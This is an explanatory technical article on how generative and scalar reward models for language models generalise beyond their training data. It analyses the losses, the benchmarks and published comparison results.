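# How generative and scalar reward models hold up outside their training data

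## The two kinds of reward model and what counts as out of distribution

A reward model is a program that rates answers written by a language model. It takes a prompt and one or more candidate answers and predicts which answer people would prefer, or which is correct. Nearly all reward models are language models. Developers start with a neural network that has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text, then train it further on examples of judged answers. The pretrained network is called the reward model's backbone.

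Most reward models follow one of two designs. A scalar reward model, which some papers call discriminative or explicit, converts the backbone's internal state into one number per answer. A generative reward model keeps the backbone's ability to generate text and outputs its judgment as tokens, either immediately or after some reasoning. Several research groups report that generative reward models do better on material absent from their training data. That would be a considerable advantage, because reward models are also used to score answers that were not in that data.

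The best-known use of reward models is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes the usual three steps. Developers first fine-tune a language model to imitate example answers. Next, they sample pairs of answers from it, ask people to pick the better one in each pair, and train a reward model on the choices. Finally, they adjust the language model, now called the policy, so that its answers earn higher rewards. Developers can also use a reward model without training the policy further. In best-of-n, a language model generates n answers and the system keeps the one that the reward model rates highest. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) adds a third use, in which the ratings guide revisions to a finished answer.

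In the reinforcement learning step the reward model soon faces unfamiliar answers, since every update moves the policy away from the model whose answers people compared. Ackermann and colleagues make this precise. Write $\pi^1$ for the starting model and $\pi^i$ for the policy after some updates. Given unlimited comparisons of $\pi^1$'s answers, training finds the parameters $\theta^\circ$ with the lowest loss on those answers. The next update needs $\theta^*$, the parameters with the lowest loss on $\pi^i$'s answers, and by definition

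$$\mathcal{L}^{\pi^i}(\theta^\circ) \geq \mathcal{L}^{\pi^i}(\theta^*),$$

with equality typically only at the very start. More comparisons from the old model do not close the gap. No setting of the parameters reproduces human judgment exactly, so training settles on a compromise, and the best compromise depends on which answers it has to fit.

Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) observe in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that the number of possible token sequences grows exponentially with length. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ different twenty-token answers. Any training set covers practically none of them, and even a light rewording produces an input that was probably not in the training data. This is another reason some extrapolation is unavoidable, though how far a reward model must extrapolate varies.

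### One number from a linear head

An example from *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) illustrates both designs. The prompt asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. Answer A is "Dolphin and shark." Answer B is "Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins." The scores and probabilities below are invented.

A scalar model reads the prompt followed by answer A. At each token the backbone computes a hidden state, a list of numbers (usually thousands) that encodes the text so far. In an ordinary language model, an unembedding matrix converts the last hidden state into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores determine the probabilities of the next token. A scalar reward model has no use for that matrix. For the reward models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the developers replaced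 it with a projection layer that outputs one value. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same arrangement as the standard one: a linear head on the hidden state of the last token. In the notation of Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$r(x,y) = \langle \mathbf{u}, \mathbf{h}_{x,y} \rangle,$$

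where $\mathbf{h}_{x,y}$ is the hidden state and $\mathbf{u}$ is the head, a list of weights of the same length. The operation multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. If the hidden state had just three entries, (1, −2, 4), and the head were (0.5, 0.25, 0.5), the reward would be 0.5 − 0.5 + 2 = 2.0. The model then reads the prompt again, this time followed by answer B, and outputs perhaps 0.5. At no point does it process the two answers together.

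To learn from human choices, the model needs a link between scores and preferences. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, supplies it:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

With scores of 2.0 and 0.5 the difference is 1.5, and the predicted probability that people prefer A is $\sigma(1.5) \approx 0.82$. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability given to the choice that people actually made,

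$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

averaged over all pairs, with $y_w$ the winning answer and $y_l$ the losing one. If the annotator chose A, the loss is about 0.20. If the annotator chose B, it is about 1.70, and the resulting update pushes B's score up and A's down much harder. These updates change the backbone as well as the head.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to both does not change it, so a score of 2.0 means little without the score of another answer to the same prompt. Some scalar models learn an absolute scale instead. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) uses discriminative verifiers as a baseline, and these learn from solutions labelled correct or incorrect and output an estimated probability of correctness.

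### A verdict in tokens

A generative reward model keeps the unembedding matrix and receives the judging task as text. The simplest version is the verdict-token judge. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, give it an instruction, the user's input and both responses in a single string $s$, and ask for "A" if the first response is better and "B" if the second is. The probability of each letter as the next token is the judgment. Training uses the same next-token loss as ordinary language modelling. For a pair in which people preferred the first response it is

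$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \pi(\text{A} \mid s).$$

The verdict-token judge is mathematically close to the scalar model. If the probabilities of all tokens other than A and B are negligible, then $\pi(\text{A} \mid s) = \sigma(z_A - z_B)$, where $z_A$ and $z_B$ are the raw scores that the unembedding matrix assigns to the two letters. Wang and colleagues use this to derive the Bradley-Terry loss with the letters' scores in place of the rewards. Both designs also compute their scores linearly from hidden states. The scalar model applies one new list of weights to two hidden states, one per answer, whereas the judge applies two existing rows of the unembedding matrix to a single hidden state. The backbone computes that state from an input containing both answers and an explicit question.

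A verdict-token judge can also rate one answer alone. Zhang and colleagues append the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" to a problem and a proposed solution, and use the probability of "Yes" as the score. *RLBFF* (2025) asks whether the answer satisfies a stated principle, and uses the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No". That paper classifies its one-token version as a "scalar" reward model even though its reward comes from vocabulary tokens, so labels in this literature are not a reliable guide to how a model was built.

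The reasoning judge writes a rationale before its verdict. For the ocean question, one trained judge from Mahan and colleagues noted that answer A named two species but lacked detail, that answer B was more detailed but listed three species where the user had asked for two, and that A was therefore more suitable. It then output the letter A. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) writes the process as a product,

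$$P(c, l \mid x, y_A, y_B) = P(c \mid x, y_A, y_B)\cdot P(l \mid x, y_A, y_B, c),$$

with $c$ the rationale (the paper's term is critique) and $l$ the verdict. The model samples $c$ one token at a time, and then predicts $l$ with $c$ in its context.

Because the rationale is a random sample, a second run can produce a different one and a different verdict. Voting reduces this variation. Zhang and colleagues draw several rationales for the same solution, usually 32, and average the probability of "Yes" that follows each. With three rationales and probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7, the score is 0.6. Voting can't help a scalar model, which gives the same answer the same score every time. Generating rationales takes a lot of computation. *RLBFF* estimates that the reasoning judge uses roughly 100 times as much as its one-token counterpart.

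Training a reasoning judge requires rationales, which preference datasets seldom contain. In one of the recipes that Mahan and colleagues test, the next-token loss covers both the rationale, now written $r$, and the verdict $I$: $-\log \pi(r \mid x,y_1,y_2) - \log \pi(I \mid x,y_1,y_2,r)$. The rationales can come from the judge itself, in which case the developers keep those that led to the right verdict, or from another model that is shown the right verdict and writes a rationale to justify it. Keeping rationales by their verdict is a weak filter because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a guess between two verdicts is right half the time, so plenty of bad reasoning gets through. To address this, they showed a correct reference solution to the model that wrote the training rationales.

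Some generative judges have no special training. This approach, usually called LLM-as-a-judge, uses a general-purpose language model with only a prompt. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reprints a widely copied prompt that asks for a short comparison and then a verdict of A or B, or C for a tie, and tells the model to ignore the order and length of the answers. When a paper reports on "generative reward models", it matters whether they are trained as judges or only prompted.

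Implicit reward models are a distinct category that comes from direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The reward of an answer is proportional to how much more probable the trained policy makes it than a reference model does. An implicit reward model is not prompted to judge an answer and does not output a verdict, so results about it do not automatically apply to generative judges.

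A reward model can rate one answer alone (pointwise scoring) or compare two side by side (pairwise scoring), and this choice is separate from whether it outputs a number or a verdict. Wu lists the two choices as different dimensions of design. Experiments often vary both at once, typically by comparing a scalar model that reads each answer alone with a judge that reads both. Any difference in accuracy could then come from the output format, the side-by-side view, or both.

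Seeing two answers side by side lets the judge check one against the other, but its verdict can depend on which answer comes first. Verdicts can also be circular, with A over B, B over C and C over A, which is impossible with scalar scores. Ranking eight answers takes eight readings with a scalar model and 28 comparisons with a pairwise judge that checks every pair, or 56 if it checks each pair in both orders. Reinforcement learning needs a number for each answer, which a pairwise judge does not supply directly. Wang and colleagues get one by generating a reference answer, comparing the new answer with it in both orders, and averaging the two probabilities that the new answer wins. *RRC* (2026) argues that this sort of conversion fits poorly with generative models' training, which teaches them to compare answers.

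### Three kinds of shift

Test data are in-distribution for a reward model when they come from the same source as its training data, such as a held-out portion of the same preference pairs, and out-of-distribution when they come from another source. The same benchmark can therefore be in-distribution for one reward model and out-of-distribution for another. Only the preference data count as training data here. If none of the training comparisons involved code, then code is out-of-distribution, even for a reward model whose backbone was pretrained on millions of pages of it.

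A domain shift is a change in subject matter. For example, Razin and colleagues train reward models on UltraFeedback, a large collection of comparisons between general assistant answers, and test them on mathematics and code.

A prompt shift is a change in the kind of request. A reward model might learn from questions such as "How does photosynthesis work?" and then rate one-sentence summaries of a textbook page about photosynthesis. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) uses the term more broadly, for any difference between training and test prompts. In its example, the model learns from summaries of Reddit posts and then rates summaries of news articles.

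A style shift changes the wording or format of the answers but not the prompt. Razin and colleagues produce one by paraphrasing the UltraFeedback answers or translating them into another language. Lin and colleagues define a related but looser category, the response shift, in which the prompts stay the same but a different language model writes the answers. Those answers differ in their mistakes as well as their phrasing, so a response shift usually changes more than style.

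Few tests isolate one kind of shift. Moving from chat to code changes the subject, the request and the look of the answers at once, so a low score on code can't be traced to any one of these changes.

### The test sets that recur

Most of the experiments measure accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the reward model rates the better answer higher. Guessing gives 50%. The experiments repeatedly use three public test sets.

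*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,985 items in four main sections called Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. Each item has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one, and the reason for the choice is meant to be checkable. A typical Reasoning item pairs a working Python function with a buggy version, and many Safety items pair a refusal with a harmful reply.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reward models detect small errors. In one item, the correct answer explains that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong answer is the same text with "superposition" changed to "entanglement". Every answer comes in three styles (short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting), so each prompt has nine comparisons between a correct and a wrong answer. The "hard" score covers the three in which the wrong answer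 has the more elaborate style.

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang et al., 2024) contains 350 pairs of answers to questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair, one correct and one incorrect. An item might be a college-level physics question with ten options and two worked solutions that choose different options. A generative judge sees each pair in both orders and fails the item if its two verdicts contradict each other. Under that rule, a judge that guesses at random each time, without ties, scores about 25%, while a scalar model that assigns random scores would still get 50%.

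### A smaller drop or a higher level

"Generalises better" can mean either that a model's accuracy drops less from in-distribution to out-of-distribution data, or that its out-of-distribution accuracy is higher, regardless of its in-distribution accuracy. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) drew this distinction for image classifiers, and it applies unchanged to reward models. The figures in this table are invented.

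| Model | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Judge P | 72% | 68% | 4 points |
| Judge Q | 88% | 75% | 13 points |

A smaller drop does not make a model the better choice on the new data, since a model that flips a coin has no drop. Judge P has a much smaller drop than the scalar model but is the worse choice on the new data, and Judge Q is the best choice there despite having the largest drop.

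Someone picking a reward model for a new domain needs to know how accurate it is there, but testing whether the generative format itself helps with transfer requires separating transfer from general quality. Taori and colleagues do this by measuring effective robustness. They fit a curve through many ordinary models to predict out-of-distribution accuracy from in-distribution accuracy, then measure how far a given model lies above the curve. If scalar models that score 88% in distribution usually reach 77% on the new data, then Judge Q, with the same 88% but only 75% on the new data, is two points below the prediction, even though its out-of-distribution accuracy is high.

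The drop is also hard to interpret when the two test sets differ in difficulty or label quality. Taori and colleagues chose image sets whose labels humans had thoroughly checked. Such matched test sets are seldom available for reward models. Lambert and colleagues note that disagreement among annotators caps accuracy on some older preference test sets at 60 to 70%, while the items in their own test set have verified answers.

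Noise of that kind can make a model appear to transfer better than it does. Suppose a judge is right on 90% of pairs and a scalar model on 80%, both in and out of distribution. If a random 20% of the in-distribution labels are wrong, the measured accuracies there are 74% and 68%, a gap of six points. On an out-of-distribution set with clean labels, they are 90% and 80%, a gap of ten points. The judge's measured lead is four points larger out of distribution, even though neither model's true accuracy changed.

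## Replacing the scalar head with a verdict token

The most direct test of the generative format is to train two copies of one backbone on the same preference pairs. One copy has a linear head and outputs a number for each answer, while the other keeps its unembedding matrix and outputs A or B, with no rationale. Wang and colleagues ran this comparison to obtain baselines for their reward model, GRAM. Because GRAM combines a verdict token with an extra pretraining stage, the baselines are better evidence about the format than GRAM itself.

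The researchers used two instruction-tuned backbones, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. From each they trained a scalar model and a verdict-token judge on 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a public collection of preference data. They trained all four models for one pass through the data, with the same learning rate and batch size. They tested the models in distribution on held-out Unified-Feedback pairs, and out of distribution on RewardBench and HHH-Alignment, a set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They ran the judge on each test pair in both orders and averaged its probabilities.

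| Backbone | Reward model | Unified-Feedback (in-distribution) | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Scalar | 69.3% | 74.1% | 76.0% |
| 8B | Verdict-token judge | 66.8% | 80.0% | 80.3% |
| 3B | Scalar | 68.3% | 72.8% | 76.1% |
| 3B | Verdict-token judge | 65.3% | 78.8% | 77.2% |

With the 8B backbone, the judge scores 2.5 points below the scalar model in distribution but 5.9 points above it on RewardBench, a swing of 8.4 points. With the 3B backbone, the swing is 9.0 points. On HHH-Alignment, the swings are 6.8 points for the 8B backbone and 4.1 points for the 3B.

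All four models score higher on RewardBench than on Unified-Feedback, so it would be inaccurate to say that the judge degrades less. The 8B scalar model gains 4.8 points and the 8B judge gains 13.2. RewardBench was probably easier or had cleaner labels.

Random label errors could explain the rise, but they don't easily explain why the two kinds of model swap ranks. If a share $\eta$ of the labels is wrong at random, the measured gap between two models shrinks by a factor of $1-2\eta$, but its sign stays the same as long as $\eta$ is below half. The 8B scalar model agrees with 69.3% of the labels, so $\eta$ is at most about 31%. Even at that rate, a true 5.9-point lead for the judge would shrink to about 2.3 points, but the judge measured 2.5 points behind.

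Systematic label errors could produce the reversal. If the labellers tended to favour longer answers, a model that learned this preference would do better on held-out pairs from the same labellers and worse on a test set with checked answers. A closer fit to the labellers would then explain both the scalar model's lead in distribution and its deficit elsewhere.

Chance may also have contributed to the in-distribution deficit. In an earlier version of the experiment, Wang and colleagues describe the in-distribution test set as 1,000 pairs. At that size, the difference between two accuracies near 68% has a standard error of about two points, so neither deficit is significant by itself. On RewardBench, which has nearly 3,000 items, the standard error is a little over one point, and the judge's lead is about five times that. The direction was the same when they trained on only 40,000 pairs. However,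 they report one figure per model and do not indicate how much a second training run would change it.

The judge leads on all four sections of RewardBench. With the 8B backbone, it leads by 7.9 points on Chat, 5.8 on Chat Hard, 4.7 on Safety and 5.0 on Reasoning. With the 3B backbone, the leads are 1.3, 7.2, 5.6 and 10.0 points, respectively. On HHH-Alignment, the 3B judge leads by 8.3 points on honesty but trails by 4.3 on harmlessness and 0.6 on helpfulness, so its average lead of 1.1 points depends on honesty alone.

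The complete 8B GRAM system beats the scalar baseline by 11.0 points on RewardBench. The baseline judge alone beats it by 5.9 points, and GRAM's additional training methods add the other 5.1.

### A smaller drop without a higher level

Razin and colleagues trained many more models on far less data. They used six instruction-tuned backbones from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and trained each with three random seeds. They made five passes through a training set of either 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback or 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a collection of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. Each test set had 200 pairs, and they removed examples with a prompt or answer longer than 512 tokens.

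The domain-shift tests for the models trained on UltraFeedback were RewardMATH and the mathematics and code parts of RewardBench. The domain-shift tests for the models trained on RewardMATH were the code part of RewardBench, the original UltraFeedback test set, a paraphrase of that set and two translations of it.

The main subject of the paper is the implicit reward model. One table compares it with the scalar model and another compares it with a verdict-token judge. Charts in the appendix show all three kinds together for each backbone and test set, but no table puts the averages for the scalar model and the judge side by side. The implicit model's accuracies are identical in both tables, and the scalar model and the judge had the same training settings apart from the loss. That makes it reasonable to put their results together, averaged over backbones and test sets:

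| Training data | Reward model | In-distribution | Domain shift | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Scalar | 75.2% | 62.1% | 13.1 points |
| UltraFeedback | Verdict-token judge | 71.4% | 61.6% | 9.8 points |
| RewardMATH | Scalar | 97.1% | 50.5% | 46.6 points |
| RewardMATH | Verdict-token judge | 97.9% | 56.3% | 41.6 points |

After training on UltraFeedback, the judge's score drops less than the scalar model's only because it starts lower. Under domain shift the two are half a point apart, less than the scalar model's standard deviation of 1.2 points across seeds. The judge is ahead on code (78.6% against 75.4%) and slightly behind on both sets of mathematics problems. Establishing that the judge transfers better would require running the same domain-shift tests on a scalar model that scores 71.4% in distribution. If that model also reaches about 62%, the verdict format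 has no advantage.

After training on RewardMATH, the judge scores 5.8 points higher than the scalar model on average. Much of that lead comes from test sets where the scalar model is near chance and the judge is only slightly above it. On the original UltraFeedback pairs, the scalar model scores 48.7% and the judge 54.0%. The paraphrased and translated versions are variants of the same pairs, so four of the five test sets in the average rest on one sample of 200 comparisons. An accuracy near 50% on 200 pairs has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and extra training seeds don't reduce the error from the choice of test pairs. The code result is more informative because both models clearly beat chance, with 64.5% for the judge and 60.4% for the scalar model.

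The result is the opposite on the mathematics part of RewardBench, where the scalar model scores 98.8% and the judge 91.8%. This part covers the same subject as RewardMATH but comes from a different source.

Razin and colleagues also provide a theoretical reason to expect the two kinds to transfer similarly. They ask how one training step changes the reward of an answer outside the training data. To keep the algebra simple they freeze the backbone, so only the linear head or the unembedding matrix changes. Write $\mathbf{h}$ for the hidden state of the new answer, $\mathbf{h}^+$ and $\mathbf{h}^-$ for the hidden states of the winning and losing answers in the training pair, and $\alpha$ for the learning rate. For a scalar model, the change is

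$$\Delta r = \alpha\, g\,\big(\langle \mathbf{h}, \mathbf{h}^+\rangle - \langle \mathbf{h}, \mathbf{h}^-\rangle\big),$$

where $g$ is the probability that the model gave to the wrong ranking. The new answer's reward rises if its hidden state is more closely aligned with the winner's than with the loser's.

Their judge reads one answer and answers "Yes" or "No" when asked whether it is correct. If all other tokens have negligible probability, the expression for its reward simplifies to

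$$\Delta r \approx 2\alpha\, p(1-p)\,\big((1-p^+)\langle \mathbf{h}, \mathbf{h}^+\rangle - p^-\langle \mathbf{h}, \mathbf{h}^-\rangle\big),$$

where $p$, $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the probabilities of "Yes" for the new answer, the winner and the loser. Here too, training affects the new answer only through the alignment of hidden states. The main difference is in the weights. The scalar model applies one weight to the whole pair, while the judge weights each training answer by its own error. In the experiments the backbone changed as well, so the formulas are only a guide.

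The weights differ because the two models are trained with different losses. The scalar model uses the Bradley-Terry loss, which depends on the difference between two scores. The judge uses $-\ln p^+ - \ln(1-p^-)$, where $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the probabilities of "Yes" for the winner and the loser. This trains it to answer "Yes" for every winner and "No" for every loser. If $p^+ = 0.9$ and $p^- = 0.7$, the ranking is correct, and a Bradley-Terry loss on the corresponding log-odds would be only 0.23. The Yes/No loss is 1.31, of which 1.20 comes from the loser.

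This pressure is appropriate for a wrong solution to a mathematics problem. But a losing chat answer may be good and only slightly worse than the winner, in which case training the judge towards "No" teaches it something false. This explanation would fit the in-distribution results, where the judge trails by 3.8 points on UltraFeedback and is marginally ahead on RewardMATH. It is a conjecture, because the experiment didn't vary the loss separately.

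### One answer or two

The two studies used different amounts of data, different test sets and different losses, any of which could contribute to the disagreement between them. The likeliest explanation is that their judges read different things. The Yes/No judge is pointwise, like a scalar model. The A/B judge is pairwise, so replacing a scalar model with it changes the input as well as the output. This table sorts the reward models by input and output, including three from Mahan and colleagues:

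| Input | Linear head | Verdict token |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | Scalar models in all three papers | Yes/No judge (Razin and colleagues) |
| Both answers | PairRM (Mahan and colleagues) | A/B judges (Wang and colleagues; Mahan and colleagues) |

The 2025 survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* recommends pointwise models when each candidate needs its own score, and pairwise models for comparing and ranking candidates. A pointwise scalar model must base its preference on the difference between two separate scores, $r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$. A pairwise judge uses $z_A - z_B$, where each term can depend on both answers jointly. It can therefore represent any preference that the scalar model can, as well as others that the scalar model cannot.

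The RM-Bench item about Schrödinger's cat, where the two answers differ in a single word, shows how this could help. A scalar model has to detect the error from the wrong answer alone, while a pairwise judge can find the differing word and then only has to decide which version is right.

The Reasoning section of RewardBench, which consists of mathematics and code, has similar pairs of working and buggy programs. Both studies tested on material from this section. The A/B judges beat their scalar counterparts there by 5.0 and 10.0 points, while the Yes/No judge, when trained on UltraFeedback, beats its scalar counterpart by less than one point with mathematics and code weighted equally. This pattern is expected if reading both answers helps. But the 8B judge has its largest lead on Chat, where the two answers usually come from different models and differ throughout, so spotting a single changed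 word can't be the whole explanation.

The difference in input also complicates published comparisons. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) describe a generative judge they built while developing a language model for Indian languages. The judge reads two responses and scores 90.8% on RM-Bench. They warn that their RM-Bench scores come from pairwise comparisons and are not directly comparable with those of scalar reward models. A leaderboard that ranks both kinds together can therefore mislead. They compare their judge only with a much larger generative judge, which scores 87.3%.

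The control that would separate input from output is a pairwise scalar model, which reads both answers and then applies a linear head to the final hidden state. Its output would be $\langle \mathbf{u}, \mathbf{h}\rangle$, with positive values favouring the first answer. The A/B judge computes nearly the same thing. With $\mathbf{u}_A$ and $\mathbf{u}_B$ for the two letters' rows of the unembedding matrix,

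$$z_A - z_B = \langle \mathbf{u}_A - \mathbf{u}_B,\ \mathbf{h}\rangle.$$

If both models receive the same text, using a verdict token only changes the head's starting weights. A scalar head normally starts from new weights, while the judge's head starts from the difference between two rows of the output matrix that the language model already uses. After training on 400,000 pairs, this change alone is unlikely to make a six-point difference on RewardBench.

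The starting weights may still matter a little. Mahan and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a verdict-token judge before any judge training, and it chose the preferred answer on 52.25% of UltraFeedback pairs and 60.60% of RewardBench pairs. A fresh linear head should start near 50% on both, so the untrained judge's advantage is about two points on UltraFeedback and ten on RewardBench. A judge that keeps some of this initial ability could therefore gain more on RewardBench than in distribution.

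The same paper comes closest to the missing control. It compares a Bradley-Terry scalar model, a verdict-token judge and PairRM, which reads both answers and outputs a numerical comparison. All three were trained from the 8B backbone on 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs and scored about 73 to 74% on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, so neither the pairwise input nor the verdict token made a visible difference in distribution. These scores don't settle how the models transfer, since the Unified-Feedback results show that a model can trail in distribution and still lead elsewhere.

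### Does a ranking loss overfit?

Wang and colleagues explain their result differently. They argue that the pairwise ranking loss gives a strong training signal, and that a capable language model easily overfits when it only has to map a prompt and an answer to a number. The generative model has a harder task because each input contains an instruction and two answers. In their view, this added variety acts as a regulariser, which discourages the model from fitting peculiarities of its training data.

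Their own algebra undercuts the part about the loss. It concerns label smoothing, a technique that makes training targets less certain. For a pair in which the first answer won, the ordinary target is A with probability 1. Smoothing changes it to A with probability $1-\epsilon$ and B with probability $\epsilon$, so the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = -(1-\epsilon)\log\pi(\text{A}\mid s) - \epsilon\log\pi(\text{B}\mid s).$$

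Let $D = z_A - z_B$, so that, as before, $\pi(\text{A}\mid s) = \sigma(D)$ and $\pi(\text{B}\mid s) = \sigma(-D)$. Since $\sigma(-D) = e^{-D}\sigma(D)$, the second logarithm equals $\log\sigma(D) - D$. Substituting gives

$$\mathcal{L} = -(1-\epsilon)\log\sigma(D) - \epsilon\big(\log\sigma(D) - D\big) = -\log\sigma(D) + \epsilon D.$$

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss. The second is a penalty that grows with the judge's margin in favour of the winner.

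Without smoothing, $\epsilon$ is zero and only the Bradley-Terry loss remains. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes training a Bradley-Terry reward model as logistic regression on reward differences. Training the A/B judge is also logistic regression, on the difference between two token scores. Both minimise the same function of $D$, so the loss and its slope are the same for the same $D$, and the ranking loss can't give the scalar model a stronger signal than the judge receives. The two models differ in how they compute $D$ from their input.

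The penalty stops training from rewarding confidence beyond a set level in pairs that the judge already ranks correctly. The slope of the smoothed loss is $\sigma(D) - (1-\epsilon)$, which is zero when the judge gives the winner a probability of $1-\epsilon$. Wang and colleagues use $\epsilon = 0.1$, so the loss is lowest at 90% confidence, where $D \approx 2.2$. Pushing $D$ up to 5 would reduce the ordinary loss from 0.11 to 0.01 but raise the smoothed loss from 0.33 to 0.51.

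This derivation doesn't depend on tokens, so the same penalty applies to a scalar model with $D = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$. The published comparison includes smoothed judges but no smoothed scalar model, so it can't show whether smoothing helps one kind of model more than the other.

There is only weak evidence that more regularisation improves the judge further, as one might expect it to if regularisation were the main source of the judge's advantage. Standard label smoothing raises the baseline judge's RewardBench accuracy from 80.0% to 80.7% with the 8B backbone and from 78.8% to 79.0% with the 3B backbone. The version of label smoothing in the derivation brings the 3B judge to 80.2%, a gain of 1.4 points. Freezing the judge's embedding parameters, another way to limit what training can change, raises accuracy by 2.6 points with the 8B backbone but lowers it by 2.0 points with the 3B backbone.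 Regularising the scalar model also has mixed effects.

"Overfit" usually describes a model that fits its training examples well but does poorly on new examples from the same source. The scalar models of Razin and colleagues ranked more than 99% of their training pairs correctly, so they had plenty of opportunity to memorise, yet they still beat the judge on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. The scalar models trained on Unified-Feedback saw each pair only once, and they also led on held-out pairs. These models may have overfit to the patterns of a whole data source and not just to individual examples, but saying so comes close to restating the finding that they do well on data from that source and less well on other data.

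The claim about harder inputs is more plausible. It would explain the judge's lower accuracy in distribution, since harder inputs make the task harder to learn, and it doesn't depend on the form of the loss. But a second answer makes the input more informative as well as more difficult, and this would also be true for a pairwise scalar model. An experimenter could separate the two effects by adding unhelpful text, such as an answer to an unrelated prompt, to a pointwise scalar model's input. If difficulty acts as a regulariser, that model's accuracy on RewardBench should rise. If the benefit comes from comparing the two answers, accuracy should stay the same or fall.

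## What reasoning before the verdict adds

A verdict-token judge reads its input once and answers from the final hidden state, much as a scalar model does. A reasoning judge writes other tokens before its verdict, and each one becomes part of the input for the next. It can therefore solve the problem itself, list the errors in each answer or check the instructions, and then base its verdict on the result. This could help on unfamiliar data, where patterns learned from the training pairs are less reliable. However, few published comparisons add reasoning alone, and most also add voting, a stronger teacher model or a different training loss.

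### How developers train a reasoning judge

Developers can train a judge on its own rationales, keeping those that led to the right verdict. Mahan and colleagues do this in three rounds, with a method adapted from STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), using a different third of the training comparisons in each round. In the first round, the untrained judge writes judgments and trains on those that reach the right verdict. Each later round repeats this with the judge from the previous round.

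Filtering throws away the wrong judgments, although they contain information about which reasoning to avoid. Another of their recipes uses them through direct preference optimization (DPO). Here the training pair consists of two judgments of the same comparison, $J_w$ with the right verdict and $J_l$ with the wrong one. Each includes the rationale. With $s$ for the input and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for a frozen reference model, the loss is

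$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(J_w \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(J_w \mid s)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(J_l \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(J_l \mid s)}\right).$$

When training starts from the reference model, both ratios are initially 1 and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. The loss falls as the right judgment becomes more probable relative to the wrong one. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the judge has to move from the reference model to reduce the loss.

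Reinforcement learning works on fresh judgments throughout training. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, trained a judge called DeepSeek-GRM this way. For each training item the judge writes four judgments. A judgment earns a reward of 1 if it ranks the right answer first and −1 if it doesn't. The algorithm then compares each reward $R_i$ with the others in its group:

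$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

If three of the four judgments are right, the mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87. Each right judgment gets an advantage of 0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. The update makes the tokens of the right judgments more probable and those of the wrong one less probable. When all four are right, every advantage is zero and the item contributes nothing to the accuracy signal.

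### Early results on Llama-3.1-8B

Mahan and colleagues built all their reward models from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Before they trained it, reasoning raised the model's accuracy from 52.3% to 67.8% on UltraFeedback and from 60.6% to 75.2% on RewardBench. But training the verdict-token judge on UltraFeedback raised its RewardBench accuracy to 78.9% without reasoning, so ordinary training could also provide much of what reasoning gave the untrained model. The table compares the judges after training on UltraFeedback, with 32 votes per comparison.

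| Judge | UltraFeedback (in-distribution) | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with reasoning | 67.8% | 77.8% |
| Verdict-token | 73–74% | 78.9% |
| Reasoning, trained on filtered rationales | 67.4% | 77.1% |
| Reasoning, trained with DPO | 73.9% | 81.9% |

The DPO-trained judge matches the verdict-token judge in distribution and scores 3.0 points higher on RewardBench. The two perform about equally on Chat, Chat Hard and Reasoning, but on Safety the DPO-trained judge scores 91.0% and the best model without reasoning scores 81.8%. If the four sections count equally, this 9.2-point lead accounts for 2.3 of the 3.0 points.

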